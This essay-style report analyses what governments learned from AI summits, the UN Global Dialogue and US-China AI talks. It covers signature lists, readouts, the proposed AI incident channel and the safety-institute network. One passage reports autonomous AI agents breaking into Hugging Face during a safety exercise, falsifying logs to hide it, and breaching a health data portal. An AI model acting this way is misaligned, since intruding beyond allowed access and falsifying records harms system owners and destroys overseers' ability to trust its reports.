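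The number of signatures also overstates how many governments decided independently. Of the 58 countries, 27 are EU members whose delegations had already voted unanimously for the EU to endorse the text, so refusing to sign it afterwards would have been awkward. Other governments could learn from Hungary's and Germany's signatures that neither country objected enough to break with the rest, but not how their positions differed.

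News reports concentrated on the two refusals, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from both Paris lists too. Their absence is very hard to interpret. The Paris statement refers to participants from over 100 countries, but many came from companies, universities and campaign groups, so a country could have had people in Paris but no government delegation able to sign. A missing signature is informative mainly when the government was present, had the chance to sign and gave a reason for refusing.

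### What governments learned before the Paris summit began

Much of the negotiation took place before the leaders met. A working group on AI governance spent seven months preparing for the summit, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The group included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and was asked to identify points of consensus on subjects from technical standards to safety frameworks. Officials who took part had months to hear what others disliked. About twice as many countries later signed as had been in the group, so most of the signatories can't have taken part.

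EU governments approved the final statement quickly. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that the vote opened on 5 February and, after two extensions, closed on the evening of 6 February with every delegation in favour. On 7 February the Council's staff circulated the wording "to be adopted" in Paris, with only a small change to the title (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025). The summit opened on 10 February.

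So EU members did not need the summit to learn one another's positions on the text. The French organisers, who were collecting signatures, probably also knew more than other governments about who was hesitating. Most governments and the public learned who had signed when the list came out on 11 February.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused

Neither the American nor the British government immediately explained its position, Business Recorder reported. The American reasons have to be inferred from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and he warned other countries against cooperating on AI with authoritarian regimes. The British government later said that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

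Judging by their statements, the United States wanted less international governance, while the United Kingdom wanted a more substantive text. The list of signatories alone would have suggested that they held the same position.

The British complaint is at least consistent with the text. The signatories did not mention national security, and a footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI. In the paragraph on trust and safety, they commended the earlier summits and named only one risk, to the integrity of information. Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that its interest in security was real. But it also had reason to stay close to the new US administration, and both refusing to sign and renaming the institute would have helped with that.

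The American refusal is harder to connect to particular passages, because Vance's speech could apply to several. The signatories wanted to avoid market concentration, a goal that would affect large American companies most. They also supported a UN dialogue on AI governance and wanted AI to be sustainable and inclusive. China was one of the signatories. Any of these might have been enough for a refusal, or the administration might have objected to only one. Other governments could not tell from the refusal what change, if any, would have won an American signature.

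Before the American election of November 2024, Brookings noted that the Republican platform promised to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, but considered it unclear how a second Trump administration would view the summit process. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, three weeks before the Paris summit, so by then a careful reader would have expected little American enthusiasm. The American refusal to sign the Paris text was still informative, because the text was non-binding and contained so little on safety that the administration could have signed it and given up almost nothing.

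The British refusal was the bigger surprise, because Brookings had described the new Labour government as supportive of AI regulation and the United Kingdom had started the summit series only 15 months earlier. In each of these cases, a government could have learned as much from the list, the later British statement and a recording of Vance's speech as it did by sitting in the hall. Private conversations in Paris may have been more revealing.

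### New Delhi

The American position was much easier to predict at the next summit, in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the delegation, said there that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He noted that the administration had said this many times before. For example, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had opposed letting international bodies create frameworks for AI governance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

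Kratsios's speech helps explain the US refusal to sign in Paris. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vance had tried to move the Paris conversation from safety to opportunity. A dispute over that emphasis can't be the whole explanation, because the statement the other governments signed said far more about access, innovation and jobs than about safety. Kratsios also objected to subjecting AI to bureaucracies and centralised control, which better fits a refusal based on the statement's passages on UN governance. If that was the real obstacle, other governments could be reasonably sure of it only after hearing American speeches over the following year.

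Kratsios and under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments also came to promote what the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) called "sovereign AI technologies" for allies. Other governments could conclude that Washington would discuss selling them AI but not governing it with them, though this too was already clear to anyone who had followed American policy since 2025.

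India, as host, wanted as many countries as possible to endorse the summit's declaration. The day before its planned release, Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said there was "huge consensus" on the text and that "we are just trying to maximize the number", Common Dreams reported. He hoped for more than 80 countries, at least 22 more than had signed in Paris.

This is a natural aim for a host, but a text broad enough for 80 governments to endorse makes each endorsement less informative, as in the earlier signing example. An endorsement would not conflict with what Kratsios said, since a government can reject global governance and still endorse a voluntary statement.

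### What governments told the UN before Geneva

The UN Dialogue in July 2026 produced no text to sign, and the consultation beforehand was probably its most informative part. According to the ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group whose top priority in written submissions was capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, institutions and computing power a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. In more than 500 of the roughly 1,500 submissions, contributors asked for the process to continue after July.

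A government's ranking of its priorities may be more trustworthy than its speeches. A government that wants both safety and capacity-building can call both urgent in a speech, but in a ranking it has to put one first. Comparisons of this kind can be credible in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model.

But governments may have put capacity-building first because they hoped to get money for it, however much they worried about safety. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Secretary-General António Guterres said at the opening of the Dialogue that he would shortly recommend a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power.

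The published ranking also treats governments as a group, so it doesn't show what individual countries such as Kenya or Japan want. Over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society organisations sent the largest share, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If government submissions came mainly from the same regions, their ranking may largely reflect the priorities of countries with little AI industry. The difference between governments' priorities and everyone else's could then partly reflect a difference between poorer and richer countries.

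A careful reader could perhaps have predicted the ranking, since developing countries had been asking for this kind of help for years and the Paris signatories had already promised to assist them with it. But someone who had followed only the early summits might well have expected safety to come first, because 28 countries and the EU had launched the series with a declaration about dangerous frontier models. The consultation showed how unrepresentative those summits had been.

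Guterres also said that more than 20 governments had nominated centres to a UN-supported network for sharing AI expertise. Nominating a centre takes some effort and commits a real institution, so these governments probably want to take part. The other 170 or so may be uninterested, have no suitable centre, or just be slow.

### What the United States, the EU and China said in Geneva

In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* warned the organisers against two days of "scripted national statements". The largest powers gave mostly predictable speeches.

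According to the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), the American speaker, Katy Strickland, described AI as a new industry that would bring large benefits if adopted widely and responsibly. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* describes how the United States had voiced its opposition in September 2025, at a Security Council debate the day before the UN launched the Dialogue. A month before the Geneva meeting, a State Department official repeated that Washington opposed global standards, while accepting that governments could usefully coordinate on "real-world harms".

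The United States' attendance was less predictable. Nextgov reported that Trump had directed officials to withdraw from several international bodies and cut funding for others. By sending a speaker, even at working level, Washington showed that it preferred being heard there to staying away.

China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the session on bridging AI divides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Earlier, in June, a foreign ministry spokeswoman had called for dialogue and warned against confrontation between major powers, as Zhao (2026) reported in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*. Twelve days later, another official emphasised multilateralism, openness and inclusiveness at the launch of a white paper on global governance (China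 Daily, 2026), but none of these statements shows what China would give up for an agreement.

In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, welcomed the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance. He also asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, as Tanner and colleagues reported. These positions were unsurprising, since the EU had already passed the AI Act and backed the UN's scientific panel in Paris. Viola spoke for all 27 member states, so his statement did not show any differences among them. Germany added a little detail in its own statement, describing a centre meant to support uniform, risk-based governance across the EU, which may have been new to governments outside Europe.

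Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair, told delegates at the opening that the objective was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". The co-chairs' summary was not designed to explain those differences. According to the UN Innovation Network, its first two areas of convergence are that AI offers great promise if governments also consider its risks and build capacity, and that divides in computing power, data and skills persist. Hardly any government would disagree with these points, so they reveal little about where governments differ. Some participants in the July forum in Geneva told Tanner and colleagues that the discussion had remained abstract, though several were more positive, and more than one saw it as developing countries' first real opportunity to influence the direction of AI governance.

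### Shared understanding or hidden disagreement?

One view is that the meetings have gradually produced a shared understanding of AI's dangers. Participants in the July forum thought views of risk were converging across meetings, and partly credited the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after Bletchley Park, and the UN panel's report. Both reports cover disruption to jobs, biological threats, deepfakes and cyberattacks. Some participants said that Chinese AI law now contains the same categories of risk as the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk). If they are right, this is better evidence of a shared understanding than a signed statement, because a government that writes categories into law has to apply them.

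But a shared list of dangers does not show what governments would do about them. Governments that accept every finding in the reports can still disagree about whether to restrict any model. Scientists wrote the reports, and the UN panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they feared that recommendations would politicise the evidence.

I think Paris mainly revealed new disagreements rather than ones the earlier texts had concealed, though the opposing view is right that vague texts can conceal disagreement. The United States endorsed the Bletchley Park and Seoul texts under Biden, and there is no sign that his administration secretly objected to them. Trump's administration held a different view. The British government also changed between Bletchley Park and Paris, though its stated complaint was that the Paris text contained too little, and the earlier texts had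 dealt much more directly with the risks of frontier AI.

The UN provides a better example of a text that hid an existing disagreement. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus, yet less than a month later the United States spoke against it in the Security Council. A government can let a resolution pass because it doesn't think a vote is worth the trouble, so anyone who read the consensus as American support would have been misled. The early summits also hid a disagreement, because they invited so few countries that most of the governments that might have put capacity-building first were absent.

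There is much less evidence of what governments did learn from these meetings than of what they could have learned. Singh and Verdier, Vaishnaw and Tammsaar all had good opportunities to watch governments change or reveal their positions, but in public they spoke about process, consensus and numbers, as hosts and chairs usually do. Better evidence would be a record of what one government expected of another before a meeting, which researchers could compare with what happened. For Paris, the most useful document would be the French organisers' list, from the first week of February 2025, of the countries they expected to sign.

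## What have the United States and China learned from their official talks on AI?

The official talks between the United States and China on AI began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and outsiders can make several comparisons between the two governments' readouts. Something both governments report probably happened, because either could have contradicted the other. When only one reports it, readers learn mainly what that government wanted them to notice.

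### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and President Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to the White House readout, Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation in Geneva. The Commerce Department also sent officials. China's foreign ministry published its account on WeChat, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it. Yang Tao, the head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting for China.

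Both governments reported a constructive exchange about the risks of AI and how each country manages them, but the rest of their accounts differ. The Americans called for AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy" and complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (China). The Chinese listed global governance as another topic and said the UN should lead on it. They also protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector, and neither government mentioned the other's complaint.

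*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that American officials did not explain what misuse they meant. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, they were probably thinking of surveillance, disinformation and human rights. China's complaint was easier to identify. Washington had limited exports of advanced chips to China and, in August 2023, American investment in Chinese AI.

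English translations can be an unreliable guide to China's tone. In the Geopolitechs translation, China "expressed a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". In CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government reposted on its English website, China made clear its "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression". Both appear to translate the same Chinese sentence, so the difference in wording is not evidence of Beijing's attitude.

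American officials could have predicted most of the Chinese readout, because Beijing had already criticised the export controls and called for UN leadership. It was more useful for them to learn that Beijing would raise chips even at a meeting Washington had described as being about risk and safety.

### Who came to Geneva, and what they wanted

Singer (2026) looked back on the meeting two years later in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He wrote that the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

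The White House's list of Chinese participants only partly supports this, because China did not rely on its diplomats alone. Two of the six bodies listed, the foreign ministry and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, deal with foreign policy. The other four are the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates online services.

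But the list names institutions rather than people, and a science ministry can send someone from its international office rather than a technical expert. Geopolitechs noted that the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. In its view, Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had earlier climate talks. The two leaders of the American delegation were also policy officials, and the American readout identifies no scientists or engineers. Singer is probably right about who led the Chinese side and what they cared about, but the public record doesn't establish that one delegation had technical experts and the other had none.

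China may have wanted insight and influence as well as relief from export controls. Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese security policy, thinks these aims are part of why China joins such talks. In Geneva, a delegation with those aims could have learned more about what worried the Americans without saying anything new itself.

### Why no second round followed

The two governments had once agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs, but the dialogue lapsed for two years. No public account gives a decisive reason, though several are plausible.

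One explanation is that neither side would discuss what the other wanted. Singer says that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal, under which it would have eased export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. Another is the American election. After President Trump returned to office, his administration was lukewarm about a dialogue on AI safety, and bargaining over AI centred on chips and computing power instead.

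*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary published by the Singaporean think tank RSIS a week after the Geneva talks, anticipated both problems. It warned that export controls would complicate future talks and that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. It also argued that governments cannot fully separate talks on one subject from their broader relationship.

The Geneva talks may have been informative even though they produced no agreement. If Singer is right about the rejected deal, Washington learned what Beijing wanted in return for safety commitments, and Beijing learned that Washington would not agree to it. In Fearon's terms, the two governments may have understood each other well enough but had no bargain that both preferred to walking away. In that case, more meetings would not have helped unless one of them changed its position.

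### What changed by May 2026

A new American model seems to have changed Chinese thinking more than any meeting did. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because hackers could have used it to find weaknesses in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described how the official Chinese view changed in DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Officials first dismissed Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later they began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed.

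Singer adds that Chinese researchers had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for them, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. American officials could have learned both things without attending any talks.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on the subject. The White House had not formally announced a dialogue by then, but Bessent had told CNBC that the two sides would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Guo spoke more broadly, about developing AI as well as governing it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also expected a broad agenda, perhaps including AI's effect on youth employment,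 according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

Trump was less definite than either Bessent or Guo. Asked on Fox News about guardrails, he said that they were hard to agree on while the two countries were competing, and then that "we want to have some guardrails". He also claimed that Xi had been very surprised by how well the United States was doing in AI, but this claim flatters Trump and nobody outside the room can check it.

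### From diplomats to trade negotiators

In September 2026, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called this the "first dialogue on AI" under the two countries' trade consultations. China's foreign ministry had used almost the same phrase for the Geneva talks two years earlier. The New York talks were called a first again because different officials were now in charge.

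The talks could become more informative if the same officials handle chips, tariffs, minerals and AI safety, because each side could see what the other gives up to get what it wants, as in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model. But this arrangement would also give Beijing a reason to exaggerate or play down its concern about safety, depending on which might bring it more chips. Sun thought that leaving chips to separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. Singer would refuse any trade of chips for safety. If Washington does the same, Beijing's offers on safety would be weaker evidence of how much it wants chips.

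### "Artificial intelligence" or "super intelligence"

The Washington summit ran from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had not reached a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The next day, both governments announced that they had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue.

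The Chinese and American announcements largely match. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the dialogue covers the risks and benefits of AI and that the next round takes place in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

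Chinese statements kept the old term. When Bessent used "superintelligence" in a speech in November, the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix put the Chinese equivalent in quotation marks in iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether Xi had accepted the term or only raised no objection when Trump used it, even though the two governments were describing a meeting that had ended only the day before.

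One can infer very little about policy from the dispute. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, has called the software-sharing site Hugging Face an "SI platform". But most specialists reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. If the text setting up the incident channel used the term without defining it, one side could later argue that an accident with an ordinary model was not covered.

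### Shenzhen, and the round due in November

Bessent set out American expectations for the dialogue in a speech at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests coincide. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to iFeng, Xie named technology, trade and cultural ties as areas for more cooperation, whereas Bessent spoke about AI as a risk to manage.

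Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The White House did not publish a readout at the time, so the American account came from interviews. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders want regulations. Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included it.

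| Meeting | Both governments reported | Only American officials reported | Only China reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A constructive exchange on AI risks | A complaint about Chinese misuse of AI | A complaint about American restrictions; a call for UN leadership |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders discussed AI and more talks would follow | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors | A wish to cooperate on developing AI as well as governing it |
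| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel; a dialogue, with the next exchange due in November | An agreement to say "super intelligence" | Nothing of note |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | Both leaders want regulation; humans must take part in major military decisions | Xi's call for coordination on safety and human control |

The American and Chinese accounts overlapped most in September, when the two governments had agreed on something specific. After Shenzhen, an official in a third country would have been unwise to assume that China had accepted what Bessent described, because a government can claim progress in an interview without first agreeing on the wording with the other side.

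It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Bessent had suggested that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But on 24 November, five days after that meeting, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave the date as 27 November and reported that the two teams had been discussing the agenda and participants in person and online. By 3 December, Trump and Xi were days away from meeting again, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

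### What the chip controls revealed

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

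Beijing probably learned more about American priorities from the rule than from Bessent's speech, because issuing the rule put the two countries' trade truce at risk. Under the truce, the United States had agreed to hold off on new technology restrictions in exchange for a steady supply of Chinese minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. American officials were already complaining that the minerals were arriving too slowly, and the truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. An administration that cared mainly about a smooth summit would not have issued the rule that week, so the rule comes close to being a costly signal.

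But Beijing could not be sure whose priorities it was seeing. The Commerce Department issued the rule, though according to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. So the Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, also helped to write the restrictions that China most dislikes. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and he told journalists that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

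China handled the dispute differently than in 2024. After Geneva, the foreign ministry included its protest about American restrictions in its readout of the AI talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that Beijing's readout after Shenzhen did not mention chips. Xi said only that the two sides should manage differences they could not resolve immediately, which The Straits Times took as a veiled reference to the new restrictions. Beijing may have wanted to protect its relationship with Trump, whom analysts consider its best hope of avoiding harsher controls. Or it may have decided to keep the subjects separate, as Sun had recommended. China still cared about chips, since its commerce ministry was threatening retaliation in the same week.

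China's purchases suggest that its aims in Geneva were also more complicated than simply getting more American chips. After the Trump administration decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing delayed purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would make the country dependent on the United States, Lee told DigiChina. Chinese AI companies wanted the computing power, but the security establishment feared that buying the chips would slow the growth of China's own chip industry. A government can sincerely object to restrictions without wanting to buy everything they block. American officials learned this from the delayed purchases rather than from China's complaint in Geneva.

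### Did the talks reveal anything new?

Supporters of the talks argue that each government needs to know how the other sees the danger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could be a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce misreading between rivals. But he thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

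There is a real danger that either government could mistake an accident involving the other country's AI agents for an attack. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article, asks what would happen if agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not an attack. If they had talked regularly about how their companies test and control agents, each would have some reason to consider an accident plausible.

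Sceptics can answer that the leaders mostly repeat themselves. When Xi asked in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, he was restating his Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Trump told Fox News that both leaders want regulation, but in the same week he promised other Asia-Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" regulation of AI. He may see no contradiction, but a Chinese official would have trouble working out the American negotiating position from these two statements. The day after Shenzhen, Bessent said the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*.

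Reassurances are even less informative. On 1 December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". He may well have meant it, but an administration that did want to strangle China's AI industry would say the same thing.

The sceptics are right about most of the public statements, but they overlook the incident channel. In New York the Americans made a specific proposal for a direct channel for AI incidents, and within days China accepted at least the principle. Washington could not have learned from published Chinese strategies that Beijing would accept such a channel, or that it would do so while the dispute over chips continued. This is the clearest case of the talks revealing something about what one side would accept. The discovery is still limited, because neither government has made the channel's terms public,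 and a government can accept such a proposal without giving anything up.

### What the incident channel would need

Bessent suggested that each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

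The governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says alerts involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

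Governments also need to learn of AI incidents before they can report them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, a shared threshold for passing them on, and technical staff to handle them.

Even then, an alert is only partly credible. A government that had launched an attack would want the other side to think it was an accident, so it has a reason to send the same message as a government whose company had made a mistake. To see how much the design matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that one country detects 100 intrusions by the other's AI agents, 80 of them accidents and 20 attacks.

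In the first version of the channel, nobody can check an alert. The other government reports 72 of the accidents and passes off 16 of the attacks as accidents. In the second, alerts must include technical evidence, so it can pass off only 4 attacks as accidents. In the third, alerts include equally good evidence, but companies tell their government about so few accidents that it reports only 36.

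| Version of the channel | Attacks among intrusions with an alert | Attacks among intrusions without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check alerts | 16 of 88 (18%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Alerts include evidence | 4 of 76 (5%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Alerts include evidence, but companies report few accidents | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

Before any alert, the chance that an intrusion is an attack is 20%. An alert that nobody can check lowers it only to 18%, so the receiving government learns almost nothing. An alert backed by evidence lowers it to 5%. Silence then becomes a reason for alarm, because most accidents would have produced an alert. If companies report few of their accidents, silence is much weaker evidence of an attack, since the other government may not know what happened.

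But sharing enough evidence to explain an accident convincingly might expose how a company monitors its models or which weakness the agent exploited. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects such information. In talks about testing, Singer would similarly have the two countries compare how they organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not the methods that get models to disclose sensitive data.

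The evidence may also be wrong. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, so a government could pass on a company's records in good faith and still mislead the other side. Technical staff who already knew each other would have a better chance of sorting out such a case. This is one reason to agree with Kelly and colleagues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before the first crisis.

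## Do the meetings help governments build coalitions?

Most governments take no part in the talks between the United States and China and have too little influence to change either country's plans alone, so they have more reason to look for partners. A coalition is a group of governments that coordinate what they propose, sign or refuse. To build one, a government needs to know roughly which others would join and on what terms.

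### How a meeting can produce a coalition

A government that wants partners for the incident-warning scheme described earlier can use a meeting to find others that complain about the same problem. It shows a few of them a draft, usually in private, and notes which clauses they want to remove. Their replies help it estimate how many governments would accept the draft as it stands and how many more would accept a weaker one. Once it expects enough support, it announces the coalition, often at the next large meeting.

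A government's estimate of who else will join a coalition matters because many governments will join only if others do. For example, government A might join whatever happens, B if it has at least one partner, C if it has two, D if it has three and E if it has four. If they join one at a time, A goes first and the rest follow in order. But if C wants three partners instead of two, the process stops after B, because C and D are each waiting for the other. All five could still join if they signed on the same day, since each would then have four partners. A summit gives governments a chance to discover that they would all sign together, and a date on which to do it.

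The meetings help governments build coalitions only if governments are honest about their conditions for joining. But as in the stag hunt, a government that wants to receive other countries' warnings without sending its own has reason to encourage others to join, whatever it plans to do itself.

Low commitment makes joining easier, because a government that can leave freely needs less reassurance first. But membership is then weak evidence of loyalty, since a member can ignore the group or join a rival one and lose very little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with agreements because the agreements require little more than the states would have done anyway.

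### The network of AI safety institutes

The clearest example of a group that came out of the summits is the network of AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Governments announced it in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November that year. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Even among friendly governments, the statement of intent signed in Seoul was an imperfect guide to who would join six months later. Germany and Italy signed it but were not founding members, while Kenya became one without having signed.

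Members could learn how other institutes work, which speeches rarely show. Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a trial run for larger joint tests. In a later exercise that Singapore led, members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. They found that safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and that automated graders were not always a reliable substitute for human ones. An institute that takes part in such an exercise learns how careful its partners are and which harms they think are worth testing for, but much less about what their governments would accept in a negotiation.

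China was not a member, although it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Leaving it out probably made the members more willing to share their methods, but it also meant that they learned least about the government whose views on frontier AI were hardest to determine. Tanner and colleagues reported that a Chinese state research academy launched its own initiative in July 2026, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for evaluating models.

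The British institute dropped the word "safety" from its name in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, and the network itself became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December. The most likely reason is that the Trump administration disliked the word. If so, the other members learned that the United States would still cooperate on measuring models as long as the work was not called safety. They may not have got much cooperation, since the report on the ten-language exercise does not list the United States among its nine participating members.

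Low commitment probably helped the network survive the change of government in Washington, because there was no treaty to withdraw from and changing the name was easy. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from American membership whether Washington would act on a test result. According to Tanner and colleagues, a presidential order of June 2026 gave the lead in identifying the most advanced models to the Treasury and two security agencies. The standards agency that houses the American institute has only a consultative role. The network's members are therefore dealing with an American body that has limited influence over American policy.

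### Two groups from outside the summits

The two largest new groups originated outside the summit series. China promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, and the United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.

| Group | Began | What members signed | Members | Joint work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Announced May 2024, first met November 2024 | A non-binding statement | 10 at the first meeting | Tests of AI models |
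| WAICO | Signed July 2026 | A founding agreement that governments then ratify | 29 in July 2026, 38 by August | China has promised training for developing countries |
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | A non-binding declaration | 24 after its June 2026 summit, 25 by October | A planned shipping pilot in Panama; working groups |

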